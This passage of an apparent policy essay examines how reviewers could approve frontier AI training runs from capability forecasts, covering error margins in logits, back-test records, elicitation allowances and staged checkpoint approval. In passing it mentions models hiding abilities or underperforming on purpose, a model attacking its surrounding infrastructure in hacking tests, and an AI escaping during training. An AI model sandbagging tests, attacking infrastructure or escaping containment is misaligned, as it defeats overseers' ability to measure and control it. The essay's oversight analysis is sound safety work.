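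Even this check depends on tests hard enough to tell strong models apart. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and without the cap on tokens the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR has the same difficulty. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once models reach a test's ceiling, the forecaster has to extrapolate further, from older models.

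Harder tests take time to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, longer than the doubling time AISI had estimated in February, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. New tests also lack results from earlier models. If one model always fails a range and the next two always succeed, forecasters have no curve to fit, and they can't tell from those results how close Sol came to succeeding.

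Counting completed steps would help, as AISI does on The Last Ones, an older 32-step range. Zero Energy has no planned route, so it has no list of steps to count. Its designers could still record intermediate achievements, such as getting a first set of login details or taking over a first machine, and run older models on the range to see how far each one gets.

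## What error margin a reviewer should demand

Suppose a developer has proxy tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. It forecasts that its next model will solve 20% of them, and the capability threshold is 50%. Whether that gap is wide enough depends on how far the developer's forecasts usually miss, how much better other people could make the model perform, and how much harm a mistake could do.

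### The decision rule

The reviewer can combine the premises about the forecast, the forecasting method and later improvements into one comparison. The developer adds a margin for forecasting error to the forecast score to get an upper bound. It then adds an allowance for the elicitation gap, the difference between the score a model gets in the developer's tests and the score it could get with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The run passes if the total is below the threshold. The reviewer has to judge the other premises separately, because no margin can make up for a threshold set in the wrong place or a developer that changes its plan.

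The sums work best in logits. The logit of a pass rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. Adding logits never pushes a score past 100%, and the same error matters more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. An extra 0.4 logits turns 50% into 60%, but turns 5% into only 7%. The rule is:

f + k·s + g < T

Here f is the forecast and T the threshold, both in logits. The typical error, s, is the standard deviation of the method's errors in back-tests. The multiplier k depends on how confident the reviewer wants to be, and g is the elicitation allowance.

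### A worked example

With a forecast of 20% and a threshold of 50%, f is −1.39 and T is 0. Suppose a long record of back-tests shows a typical error of 0.4 logits and no bias. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k is 2.33 for a one-sided 99% bound, a level the model should exceed one time in a hundred. The bound is −1.39 + 2.33 × 0.4 = −0.46, or about 39%, so the run passes. Adding an elicitation allowance of 0.5 logits raises the total to 0.04, or about 51%, and the run fails.

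Few developers have a long record. If the figure of 0.4 comes from only five back-tests, it might be too small by luck, and the method's average error is uncertain too. Using Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom accounts for the possible underestimate by raising k to 3.75. Multiplying the margin by √(1 + 1/5) accounts for the uncertainty in the average error. The bound is then about 56%, which fails even without an elicitation allowance.

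| Typical error in back-tests | 99% bound | With an allowance of 0.5 logits | Highest forecast that passes with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 logits, long record | 39% | 51% | 19.3% |
| 0.4 logits, five back-tests | 56% | 68% | 10.5% |
| 0.8 logits, long record | 62% | 73% | 8.6% |

A developer with five back-tests might object that its method has no bias, so it only needs to estimate the spread of the errors. That assumption adds a fifth degree of freedom and removes the extra factor, which lowers the bound from 56% to 49%. The run would then pass because of an assumption that five results can't establish.

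An error of 0.4 logits is about ten percentage points when the score is near 50%. Pimpale and colleagues found typical errors of a similar size when they forecast scores from release dates, so assuming 0.4 logits isn't especially pessimistic.

### Error in the choice of formula

A forecast can be wrong because the formula's constants are uncertain or because the formula has the wrong shape. A developer can measure the uncertainty in the constants by refitting the formula to random selections of the small-scale runs, but refitting can't detect a wrong shape.

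*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from a field with much better theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a crew member on a Japanese fishing boat. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy, so more precise constants in the same model wouldn't have helped.

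According to Ord and colleagues, a risk estimate can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. The calculation also deserves a reviewer's attention. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found error rates of around 88% in spreadsheets, and Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was affected by a calculation error when the fitting program stopped too early.

Krajewski and colleagues directly measured how much the choice of formula matters. They fitted their own power law and a version of the broken power law to the same training runs, then extrapolated to the same larger models. The average errors were close, at 2.0 and 2.5 points, but each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the simple power law was off by 1.9 points and the broken one by 5.6. On LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the simple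 power law was off by 2.6 points and the broken one by 0.4. A developer could not have known from a good average which formula to trust on its own proxy tasks.

Suppose a second formula fits the worked example's small runs just as well but forecasts 31%. With the same typical error, its 99% bound is 53%, so the run fails even without an elicitation allowance. Averaging the two forecasts would give a bound of about 46% and hide this failure. The reviewer should use the highest bound from any formula that has passed back-tests over jumps as large as the planned one. The developer and the reviewer need to agree on the formulas beforehand, because anyone who tries enough of them will find some that cross the threshold and others that stay well below it.

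The typical error of 0.4 logits should also come from back-tests at the planned extrapolation ratio, because those back-tests already include much of the error that wrong formulas caused in the past.

### The size of the elicitation allowance

An allowance of half a logit is modest, raising a measured score of 20% to 29%. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for simple and state-of-the-art scaffolds differed by about half a logit on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but by 1.7 logits on SWE-bench Verified. The Naptime project's improvement from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows was 3.8 logits. With an allowance of 3.8 logits and a typical error of 0.4, only a forecast below 1% would pass.

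The developer can shrink the gap by testing its existing models properly. The EU has a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, matched to the abilities of likely misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). METR's example safety framework (2025), which is based on the code, includes "appropriate safety margins" as well as strong elicitation. The margin is necessary because no team can draw out everything that the internet eventually will, as thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

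The appropriate margin depends on how long the approval lasts and who might get hold of the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches an example with a buffer for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the pretraining compute. Once the improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. A developer could convert such a buffer into logits by giving an outside team a year-old model and the latest tools, then comparing the team's score with the original test score.

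The allowance for elicitation gain is also a forecast and can be wrong. If the gain averages 0.5 logits but varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the forecasting error, the two errors have a combined standard deviation of 0.5 logits. This raises the 99% bound in the worked example from 51% to 57%. The developer should also check that it isn't counting the same gain twice. If its back-tests scored the larger models with tools that didn't exist when the small models were tested, the forecasting error already includes some of the elicitation gain.

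### What a track record can prove

Back-tests also let the reviewer check the bound directly, by counting how often the true result exceeded it. Suppose the method has never failed in n independent, comparable back-tests. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

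| Back-tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten back-tests without a failure are compatible with a method that fails one time in four. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 back-tests if none fail, or 93 if one does.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a less demanding calculation. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a method is and then sees n successes in a row, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The expected chance of failure would then be 1% after 98 successful back-tests and one in twelve after ten. This figure averages over all the possible failure rates, while the table gives a limit that the rate probably doesn't exceed. A reviewer concerned with rare disasters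 has good reason to prefer the limit.

Either way, frontier runs are too few. A developer that finished four a year would need 75 years to collect 299 results.

A developer that counts every benchmark as a separate back-test overstates its evidence, because a model that turns out stronger than expected usually does so on several benchmarks at once. Five models tested on twelve benchmarks would make 60 back-tests. If the errors on different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 within each model, the twelve results for one model carry about as much information as two independent ones. The 60 back-tests are then equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is around 28% instead of 5%.

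A developer can afford hundreds of small runs, but the reviewer must decide whether they are comparable to the run being forecast. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem with software. They point out that a good record with past products helps only if the new product belongs to the same population, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. They ask whether building a system to land an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that controls its flight. A forecaster might ask the same about a 2024 pretraining run and a 2026 run that adds months of reinforcement learning and uses a recipe partly designed by AI.

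A perfect record is also weaker evidence if the developer chose the method after seeing the back-test results. A method that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing ten back-tests in a row. If a developer tries 20 such methods, and they fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass all ten, and the developer could then truthfully report that its method has never failed.

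Even after 299 clean and comparable back-tests, a reviewer could be only 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 1%. In the worst case, where the method always fails if that limit is wrong, the overall chance of failure is nearly 6%. This is far too pessimistic for most purposes, but it shows why a safety case needs to state its confidence in a claim separately from the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that a claim about safety can rarely be certain and that expert judgment will probably always be part of assessing it.

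### How much confidence the harm calls for

The 99% in the worked example was arbitrary. A reviewer can derive the figure from the risk it will accept. Let q be the chance that the model crosses the threshold and c the chance that a model above the threshold causes a catastrophe despite the other safeguards. If a model below the threshold can't cause one, the risk from the run is q × c. To keep the risk below a limit L, the developer has to show that q is below L/c.

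*Safety cases for frontier AI* includes a sample limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The table gives the largest acceptable chance of crossing the threshold under that limit and under one that is a thousand times looser, assuming one run a year:

| Chance of catastrophe if the model crosses the threshold | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 10 million |
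|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.001% |

A 99% bound is therefore enough only if the reviewer uses the looser limit and the safeguards would hold 99 times in 100 against a model above the threshold. If the reviewer holds the expected number of deaths fixed, the limit must be a thousand times lower for a harm that kills a thousand times as many people. The same forecast could therefore be good enough for a threshold about fraud but far from good enough for one about engineered pandemics.

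The decision rule becomes misleading at these higher levels of confidence. Going from a 99% bound to a 99.99% bound raises k only from 2.33 to 3.72, which adds about 0.6 logits in the worked example. A developer could gain this margin by planning a slightly smaller run. But the number of clean back-tests needed to support the claim rises from 299 to about 30,000. The extra confidence comes almost entirely from assuming normally distributed errors, and a sharp break in the capability curve would produce an error that is practically impossible under that assumption.

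The reviewer should therefore give the forecast no more credit than its record supports, however small a chance the formula produces. With ten clean back-tests, the reviewer would assume that q could be as high as 26%. The safeguards would then have to fail less than 0.04% of the time against a model above the threshold to meet even the looser limit, so the safety case would depend mostly on them.

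### How aviation and nuclear safety handle this

The best-known requirement in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

No manufacturer could demonstrate this rate by testing alone. If engineers know only that a system has run for some time without failure, it has just an even chance of running that long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, they would first need to test it for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, without seeing a failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can validate such reliability in systems that depend on complex software, and they note that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. *Safety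 cases for frontier AI* presumes that a system is unsafe until somebody argues otherwise, but this presumption helps little if reviewers exempt the part of the system that is hardest to check.

Predicting a program's reliability before it exists is even harder. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". An AI developer makes a similar prediction when it forecasts dangerous abilities from a training plan.

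Engineers get most of their confidence by changing a trusted design in small steps, keeping it simple, and building it to withstand more stress than it will meet in use. Working in small steps transfers quite well to training, as a limit on the extrapolation ratio, but building in extra strength does not, because it assumes that a system under slightly more stress behaves only slightly worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often lacks this continuity, and emergent abilities raise the same doubt about AI models.

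A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is the better analogy for an inability forecast. Engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, since it matters only when something else has already gone wrong. If a plant needed an emergency shutdown once in ten years and society would accept one accident in 100,000 years, the system could fail at most once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed a shutdown every year, the system would have to be ten times as reliable. The confidence needed in a forecast likewise depends on the rest of the safety case.

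### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice that makes it useful. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because its designers reduced the dangers at each stage, not because it didn't crash in testing. In their view, AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has found a serious problem with it. They want work on the safety case to begin before development and continue until the system is retired.

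Approval before training partly answers this objection, because the developer can still change the design. But forecasting a low score doesn't by itself make anything safer. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could alter the pretraining data or the later training to limit what a model learns about chemical and biological weapons. The developer could then use the forecast to judge whether the change is likely to be enough, and the reviewer would have a safety measure to assess as well as a prediction.

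They also criticise splitting safety cases by stage, with a separate one for pretraining, since decisions at one stage affect the others. Some division seems unavoidable, because an approval regime needs a decision at a particular moment. The reviewer could still require the developer to treat the run's safety case as a first version, keep updating it, and record the eventual result next to the forecast.

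Their position on fixed numerical rules is less settled. They object to turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, and they expect many quantitative methods to be difficult to use for frontier AI. But they also recommend something like safety integrity levels, which engineers use to set how much a safeguard must reduce a particular risk. Engineers assess the risk first and derive the target from it, which is also the right order for choosing a confidence level. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to put numbers on a cyber inability argument and found it challenging, although making the estimates could improve the safety case. The same seems true of the decision rule. A total of 49% does not prove safety, but to calculate it, a developer must reveal its back-tests, its choice of formula and its elicitation allowance.

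The hardest problem Feakins and colleagues raise is severity. Engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of human extinction looks infinite, so any probability would be too high. They answer with a British principle that a developer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability. The principle is still useful for ordinary choices about a run. If a developer plans to increase compute by a factor of 30 and could first train and test a model at a fivefold increase for a small part of the budget, it should have to justify skipping that step.

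### Can any forecast rule out a catastrophe?

A few small doubts are enough to make a case for saying no. Perhaps nobody can be more than 99.9% sure of any one of three claims: that the capability curve has no sudden jump before the next model, that current models aren't hiding their abilities, and that a model at the forecast level couldn't take over the world. If we add another 0.1% for whatever is missing from this list, the total is about a 0.4% chance that the next model puts humanity on a path to extinction, which is 40 times the looser limit above.

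This calculation treats every mistake as fatal, which is too strong. A developer can be wrong about a scaling law and end up with a model that is merely better than expected. The formula that Ord and colleagues use separates the two questions:

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

A risk assessment usually reports only the chance of catastrophe if its safety argument is sound. Suppose that chance is negligible, but the argument has a 0.4% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 10%. The total risk is then 0.04%, four times the looser limit of 0.01%.

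The doubts of 0.1% are also smaller than the evidence warrants. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe the safety report for the RHIC, a particle collider in New York that had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the report's argument. The report hadn't considered that nobody could observe a world in which the Earth had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival to date is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The corrected risk was still minuscule, but the experts had missed the gap even though physicists have far better theories than AI developers do. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster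 at a later collider below 10^−40, which is so small that nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong.

This reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so disaster seems just as likely if the person holds on to it, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities of disaster people have claimed for AI are far from tiny. A frontier training run could plausibly cause serious harm in several ways, some of which the incidents of 2026 have already shown on a small scale. A run that uses the same recipe as thoroughly tested models, with a hundredth of their compute, is much more like dropping the pencil.

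A forecast doesn't have to rule out catastrophe alone. The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. Black holes from the collider should decay. If they didn't, they would probably also keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars would show that any black holes grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before. A developer could similarly combine a forecast that the model will be unable to cause a catastrophe with an isolated training cluster and tight limits on who can use the model.

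A failed forecast makes the isolation more likely to fail too, because the forecast fails when the model is stronger than expected, and a stronger model is better at breaking out. Suppose the forecast and the isolation each fail 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would happen in one run in 10,000. If isolation instead fails 30% of the time against a model that has beaten its forecast, both happen in 30 runs in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software. When separate teams write programs for the same job, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several improves reliability by much less than independence would imply. In the reviewer's calculation, c must therefore be the chance that the safeguards fail against a model that has beaten its forecast. The developer can estimate it by testing the safeguards against the strongest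 model available, and against people who play the part of a stronger one.

### What to require

The closest existing rule is in the EU's code, which, in the version in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories has also discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view. These estimates are useful for planning, but a reviewer approving a particular run needs a forecast for that run that is specific enough to be proved wrong.

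Before accepting such a forecast, the reviewer should require the following from the developer:

- It registers the forecast with the reviewer before the run starts, including the proxy tasks, the recipe, the formulas, the upper bound and the elicitation allowance.
- It discloses every earlier capability forecast, including those that failed and those made with methods it has since abandoned. A clean record is otherwise impossible to interpret.
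- It uses several formulas, agreed in advance and back-tested on the proxy tasks themselves, and the highest bound counts.
- The extrapolation ratio is no larger than the largest one at which the method has predicted withheld results on those tasks. A developer that has back-tested only fivefold jumps can apply for a fivefold jump.
- An outside team measures the elicitation gap on the developer's latest model, with permission to fine-tune it and enough time to build good tools.
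- People who didn't make the forecast repeat the calculation from the raw results, and a separate group tries to build the strongest case that the model will cross the threshold.
- It states the chance of crossing the threshold that it is asking the reviewer to accept, and how likely the safeguards are to hold if that happens.

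## Forecasts checked at stages during the run

A developer that can apply for only a fivefold jump can still reach a hundredfold jump in stages. It trains as far as its approval allows, tests the model, and uses the results to apply for the next stage. This is the main alternative to a single forecast for the whole run, and it replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones.

### How staged approval works

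1. Before training starts, the developer and the reviewer agree on the stages, as multiples of the compute of the last thoroughly tested model.
2. The developer forecasts the score on each proxy task at the end of the first stage, with a prediction interval (a range meant to contain the result with a stated probability).
3. The reviewer applies the same decision rule as for a single forecast, but approves training only to the end of that stage.
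4. The developer trains to that point and saves a checkpoint, and an outside team tests it.
5. If the result falls inside the interval, the developer adds it to the data, refits its formula and forecasts the next stage.
6. If the result falls outside, training stops until the developer has explained the miss and the reviewer has accepted a new forecast.

The last step should also apply to results that fall below the forecast, because a low result may come from a bug, a bad test, or a model underperforming on purpose.

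A hundredfold increase in compute takes ln(100)/ln(4) = 3.3 steps of 4x, or 6.6 steps of 2x. Rounding up gives four checks for 4x steps or seven for 2x steps, with a shorter final step in either case.

Take the earlier example of a run with a forecast of 20% and a threshold of 50%. Suppose the developer's last model scored 5%, the new run will use 100 times as much compute, and each doubling adds the same number of logits. Suppose also that progress turns out to be twice as fast as the developer expects:

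| Compute, relative to the last model | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 8% | 12% |
| 16x | 12% | 26% |
| 64x | 18% | 47% |
| 100x | 20% | 54% |

A reviewer who ignored the elicitation gap would have approved the whole run, which would have produced a model above the threshold. When compute grows 4x per stage, each forecast covers far fewer doublings. If the typical error is proportional to the number of doublings, it falls from 0.4 logits to 0.12, and a 98% interval for the first stage runs from about 6% to 10%. The actual score of 12% is above that interval, so training stops after 4% of the planned compute.

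The developer then refits its formula with the faster rate and forecasts 26% for the second stage. Adding the margin for error and an elicitation allowance of 0.5 logits gives 43%, so the reviewer can let training continue. A stricter reviewer would double the error estimate after such a miss, which would bring the total to just under 50%. The total for the third stage is 66%, and the run ends at 16x.

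This works only if the test is large enough. With 100 tasks instead of 1,000, a model whose true score was 8% would solve 12 or more of them about one time in ten, and the reviewer couldn't treat that as a failed forecast. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Even a developer whose 98% intervals were perfectly calibrated would have at least one unnecessary stop in 13% of runs with seven independent checks.

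The example also overestimates each checkpoint by treating it like a finished model with the same compute. Suppose the last model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the new one will use ten times as many of each. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the new model's loss after 4% of its training would be about 1.94, no better than the old model's, because the network is too large for the amount of text it has seen. A model designed for that amount of compute would reach 1.89. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which gives a finished model a further improvement that an early checkpoint hasn't had.

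So the developer has to forecast the checkpoint's score, not the score of a finished model with the same compute. It could avoid this by training separate models at 4x, 16x and 64x, but that would add 84% to the cost of the run. Training only the first two would add 20%, which seems reasonable for a run that might be dangerous.

### Every 4x or every 2x

Rules for how often to run the checks date from 2023. Anthropic's policy called for tests at every 4x increase in effective compute. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework called for them at least every 2x increase, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI planned to fine-tune its models for dangerous capabilities, then test them with and without safety measures.

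SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, preferred OpenAI's spacing. It cited research by Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a 5x increase in compute. SaferAI concluded that a model's risk could conceivably change over a compute increase of 3x or less, which would make Anthropic's spacing potentially unsafe.

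Suppose an ability rises from nothing to its full level over a 5x increase, evenly on a logarithmic scale. With checks every 4x, one check could come just as the rise begins, when nothing looks unusual, and the next after 86% of it. With checks every 2x, at most 43% of the rise can happen between two checks. If the full rise takes only a 3x increase, all of it could happen between two checks 4x apart. SaferAI's argument for checking every 2x is therefore sound, but one example of a general skill is little evidence of how often dangerous abilities emerge this quickly.

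The spacing of checks matters even more if the curve has a sharp break. With the sharpest setting in the earlier table for broken scaling laws (f = 0.1), a model at half the break's compute solves one task in 10,000, and a model at twice the break's compute solves half the tasks. That entire change could fall between two checks spaced 4x apart in compute. Checks every 2x would give one warning, a score of 7% at the break, and a still sharper break could be missed under both rules.

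Checks spaced at equal multiples of compute are also very unevenly spaced in time. If a run takes 100 days and uses compute at a steady rate, the 4x checks fall on days 4, 16, 64 and 100. The 2x rule adds days 2, 8 and 32. Both rules bunch the checks at the start, when the model is weakest, and leave a gap of 36 days at the end. A reviewer could reasonably ask for steps smaller than 2x once the forecast gets close to the threshold.

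### METR's template and the policies in force

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that developers can adapt. In it, the developer uses scaling laws to predict how much compute its models would need to exceed a threshold, rather than to predict a planned model's score.

This quantity is very hard to estimate when the crossing is still far off. In the worked example, the developer's original rate of progress would put the crossing at about 6,000 times the last model's compute, but the true rate puts it at 78 times. By the second check, the developer has seen the faster rate and can work out that the crossing is less than a fivefold increase in compute away. The reviewer should therefore use the low end of the developer's range for the crossing point and expect it to change a lot after each check.

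METR wrote the template for developers behind the frontier and warns that its later stages may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. At first, the developer uses benchmarks that are cheap to run and discusses its scaling laws with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model reaches any benchmark threshold, the developer must write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before training its leading models further. This case draws on test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour, and the accompanying report must justify how much further training would be safe. A third party must approve it, and the developer must not train beyond what it allows.

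The template also requires a full round of tests for any model with at least 4x more effective compute than the last one tested, and at least every six months to catch improvements in post-training. These requirements make up most of a staged approval system, but the template has no rule for results that differ from the forecast. A developer whose predictions were badly wrong at every check could keep training as long as its safety cases still put the model below the thresholds, even though the repeated errors would be good evidence that its next prediction was unreliable.

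Published company policies are mostly looser. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of them as of December 2025. Nine specify when or how often the company will test its models, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven do both. But those conditions usually apply once a model has reached a dangerous level without adequate protection, which is a much later trigger than a failed forecast.

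OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) works this way for systems that reach the Critical threshold. In its November post, OpenAI defines the stages between its safety reviews by how people use the model (research, internal deployment and external deployment). All of training falls within the research stage, so these reviews don't limit how far a run can go. OpenAI's separate May 2026 framework for complying with the EU code and California law covers externally deployed models and only some internal risks.

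The EU's code comes closest to requiring a forecast, since signatories estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. The tiers must be measurable. According to the text METR quotes, at least one must be a tier the model has not reached, so a signatory always has a next tier to forecast.

The code calls for a date, but a reviewer needs an amount of compute. Suppose a signatory estimates that it will reach the next tier between January and September, and that its current run will go from 16x to 100x compute in that period. This could mean that the run will reach the tier at any of the remaining checks, or that a different model will reach it. The signatory would also have to say which run it meant and what score it expected at each check.

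Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity are a form of staged approval measured in loss, but each stage could cover a very large increase in compute. By the earlier calculation, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would take between six and 23 times the compute, so the industry would need intermediate limits to match even the old spacing of Anthropic's checks.

### Two runs that waited

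In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller ones, which is the nearest public example of a developer gathering evidence in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that it restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before the report, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

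In one test described in the same post, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures describe how an existing model behaves, and the post's results on exploits describe what it can do.

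None of this is a forecast of what the restarted run would produce. OpenAI said the delayed runs were for future versions of Astra, so the published tests were of a predecessor. It didn't publish the results of the smaller runs, which would have been the natural basis for a forecast. OpenAI may have made a forecast privately. In its 7 August post, it explained how it came to suspect Critical hacking ability, citing only expert assessments and evaluations of Astra "over the past few days".

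Anthropic's delay came before pretraining. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The National quotes Amodei saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

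The public evidence mostly concerns security and staffing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted computing clusters, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also assesses whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. These assessments would be useful in a staged scheme because a new algorithm can invalidate a forecast. But the reported measures don't include a prediction of the next model's capabilities. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that ideally Amodei would make "a much better safety case".

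Outsiders can't check much of this either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It accepts that a real delay happened, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors in October and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. A reviewer in a staged scheme would need more, including the compute logs and access to the checkpoints.

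Both companies waited while they improved their safeguards. Neither was claiming that its next model would be too weak to be dangerous, so neither needed a capability forecast for its argument. Their delays show that a leading developer can hold back a large run for weeks, but they are not evidence that forecasts checked at stages would work.

### Post-training and the checks

A pretraining checkpoint is a base model, so testing it directly would miss much of what it could do after reinforcement learning. The developer can briefly post-train a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, but then has to allow for the difference between this short post-training and the full version.

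The developer could measure this difference on its last model. If that model scored 3% after the short course and 5% after the full one, the gain was 0.53 logits. Adding the same gain to a checkpoint that scores 12% after the short course gives an estimate of 19% after the full one. The gain could easily be larger for a stronger model, as Khatri and colleagues' results with Scout suggest, so the developer should treat this estimate as a minimum.

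The spacing rules can also miss gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose 80% of a run's compute goes to pretraining and 20% to reinforcement learning. The second stage increases total compute by a factor of only 1.25, so neither a 4x nor a 2x rule would necessarily trigger a check during that stage, even if it produced most of the gain in hacking ability. Using effective compute would fix this only if somebody had already worked out how much pretraining the reinforcement learning was worth. It is simpler to count reinforcement-learning compute separately, with a first check after a fixed amount and another each time that compute doubles.

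### Testing takes time

Good tests take days or weeks, and the developer has to decide what to do with its chips in the meantime. If each check takes two weeks and the run waits, the 4x rule adds six weeks to a 100-day run and the 2x rule adds twelve. These figures leave out the final check, which comes after training has ended. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one developer accepted the 2x rule, it could lose most of its lead on a single run, so it would be under pressure to make the tests quicker and worse. That pressure is a good argument for imposing the same rule on all developers.

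Letting the run continue during the tests can defeat the purpose of checking it in stages. In the 100-day run, a two-week check that starts on day 4 ends on day 18, when the run has used 4.5 times as much compute as on day 4, so a 4x step becomes an 18x step. A check that starts on day 64 ends on day 78, when the run has used only 1.2 times as much. The developer could therefore keep training during the later checks, as long as the reviewer's approval covers the extra compute. Quick automated tests at every saved checkpoint would help between checks, though they are unlikely to reveal an ability that takes good tools to draw out.

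### After a stop

If a checkpoint fails a test, the developer can go back to the previous one, change something such as the mixture of data, and try again. SaferAI calls this the naive method and thinks it is risky. Changes made late in a run may be shallow and leave the underlying ability in place. A developer who makes only the smallest change that passes the test will also tend to select models that show less of the ability on the test than they would in real use.

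Repeated attempts make this much worse. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing by luck or by gaming the test, a developer that makes up to five attempts has a 41% chance of getting one through, assuming the attempts are independent. The reviewer should therefore count the attempts and use new tasks after each failure. SaferAI also warns that a model just below the threshold in every domain may be more dangerous than one above it in a single domain. A developer that keeps adjusting its run until the model passes every test could produce such a model.

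SaferAI would rather developers predict dangerous capabilities with detailed "risk scaling laws" and build in countermeasures from the start of the run. It admits the methods need more research. Staged checks could supply some of the data for that research, since each stage pairs a forecast with a result on the proxy tasks.

### Containment has to come first

A check happens at the end of a stage, after the model has gained whatever capabilities that stage gives it. In a reinforcement learning stage, the model may have been running code the whole time before the check, and OpenAI's September escape happened during training.

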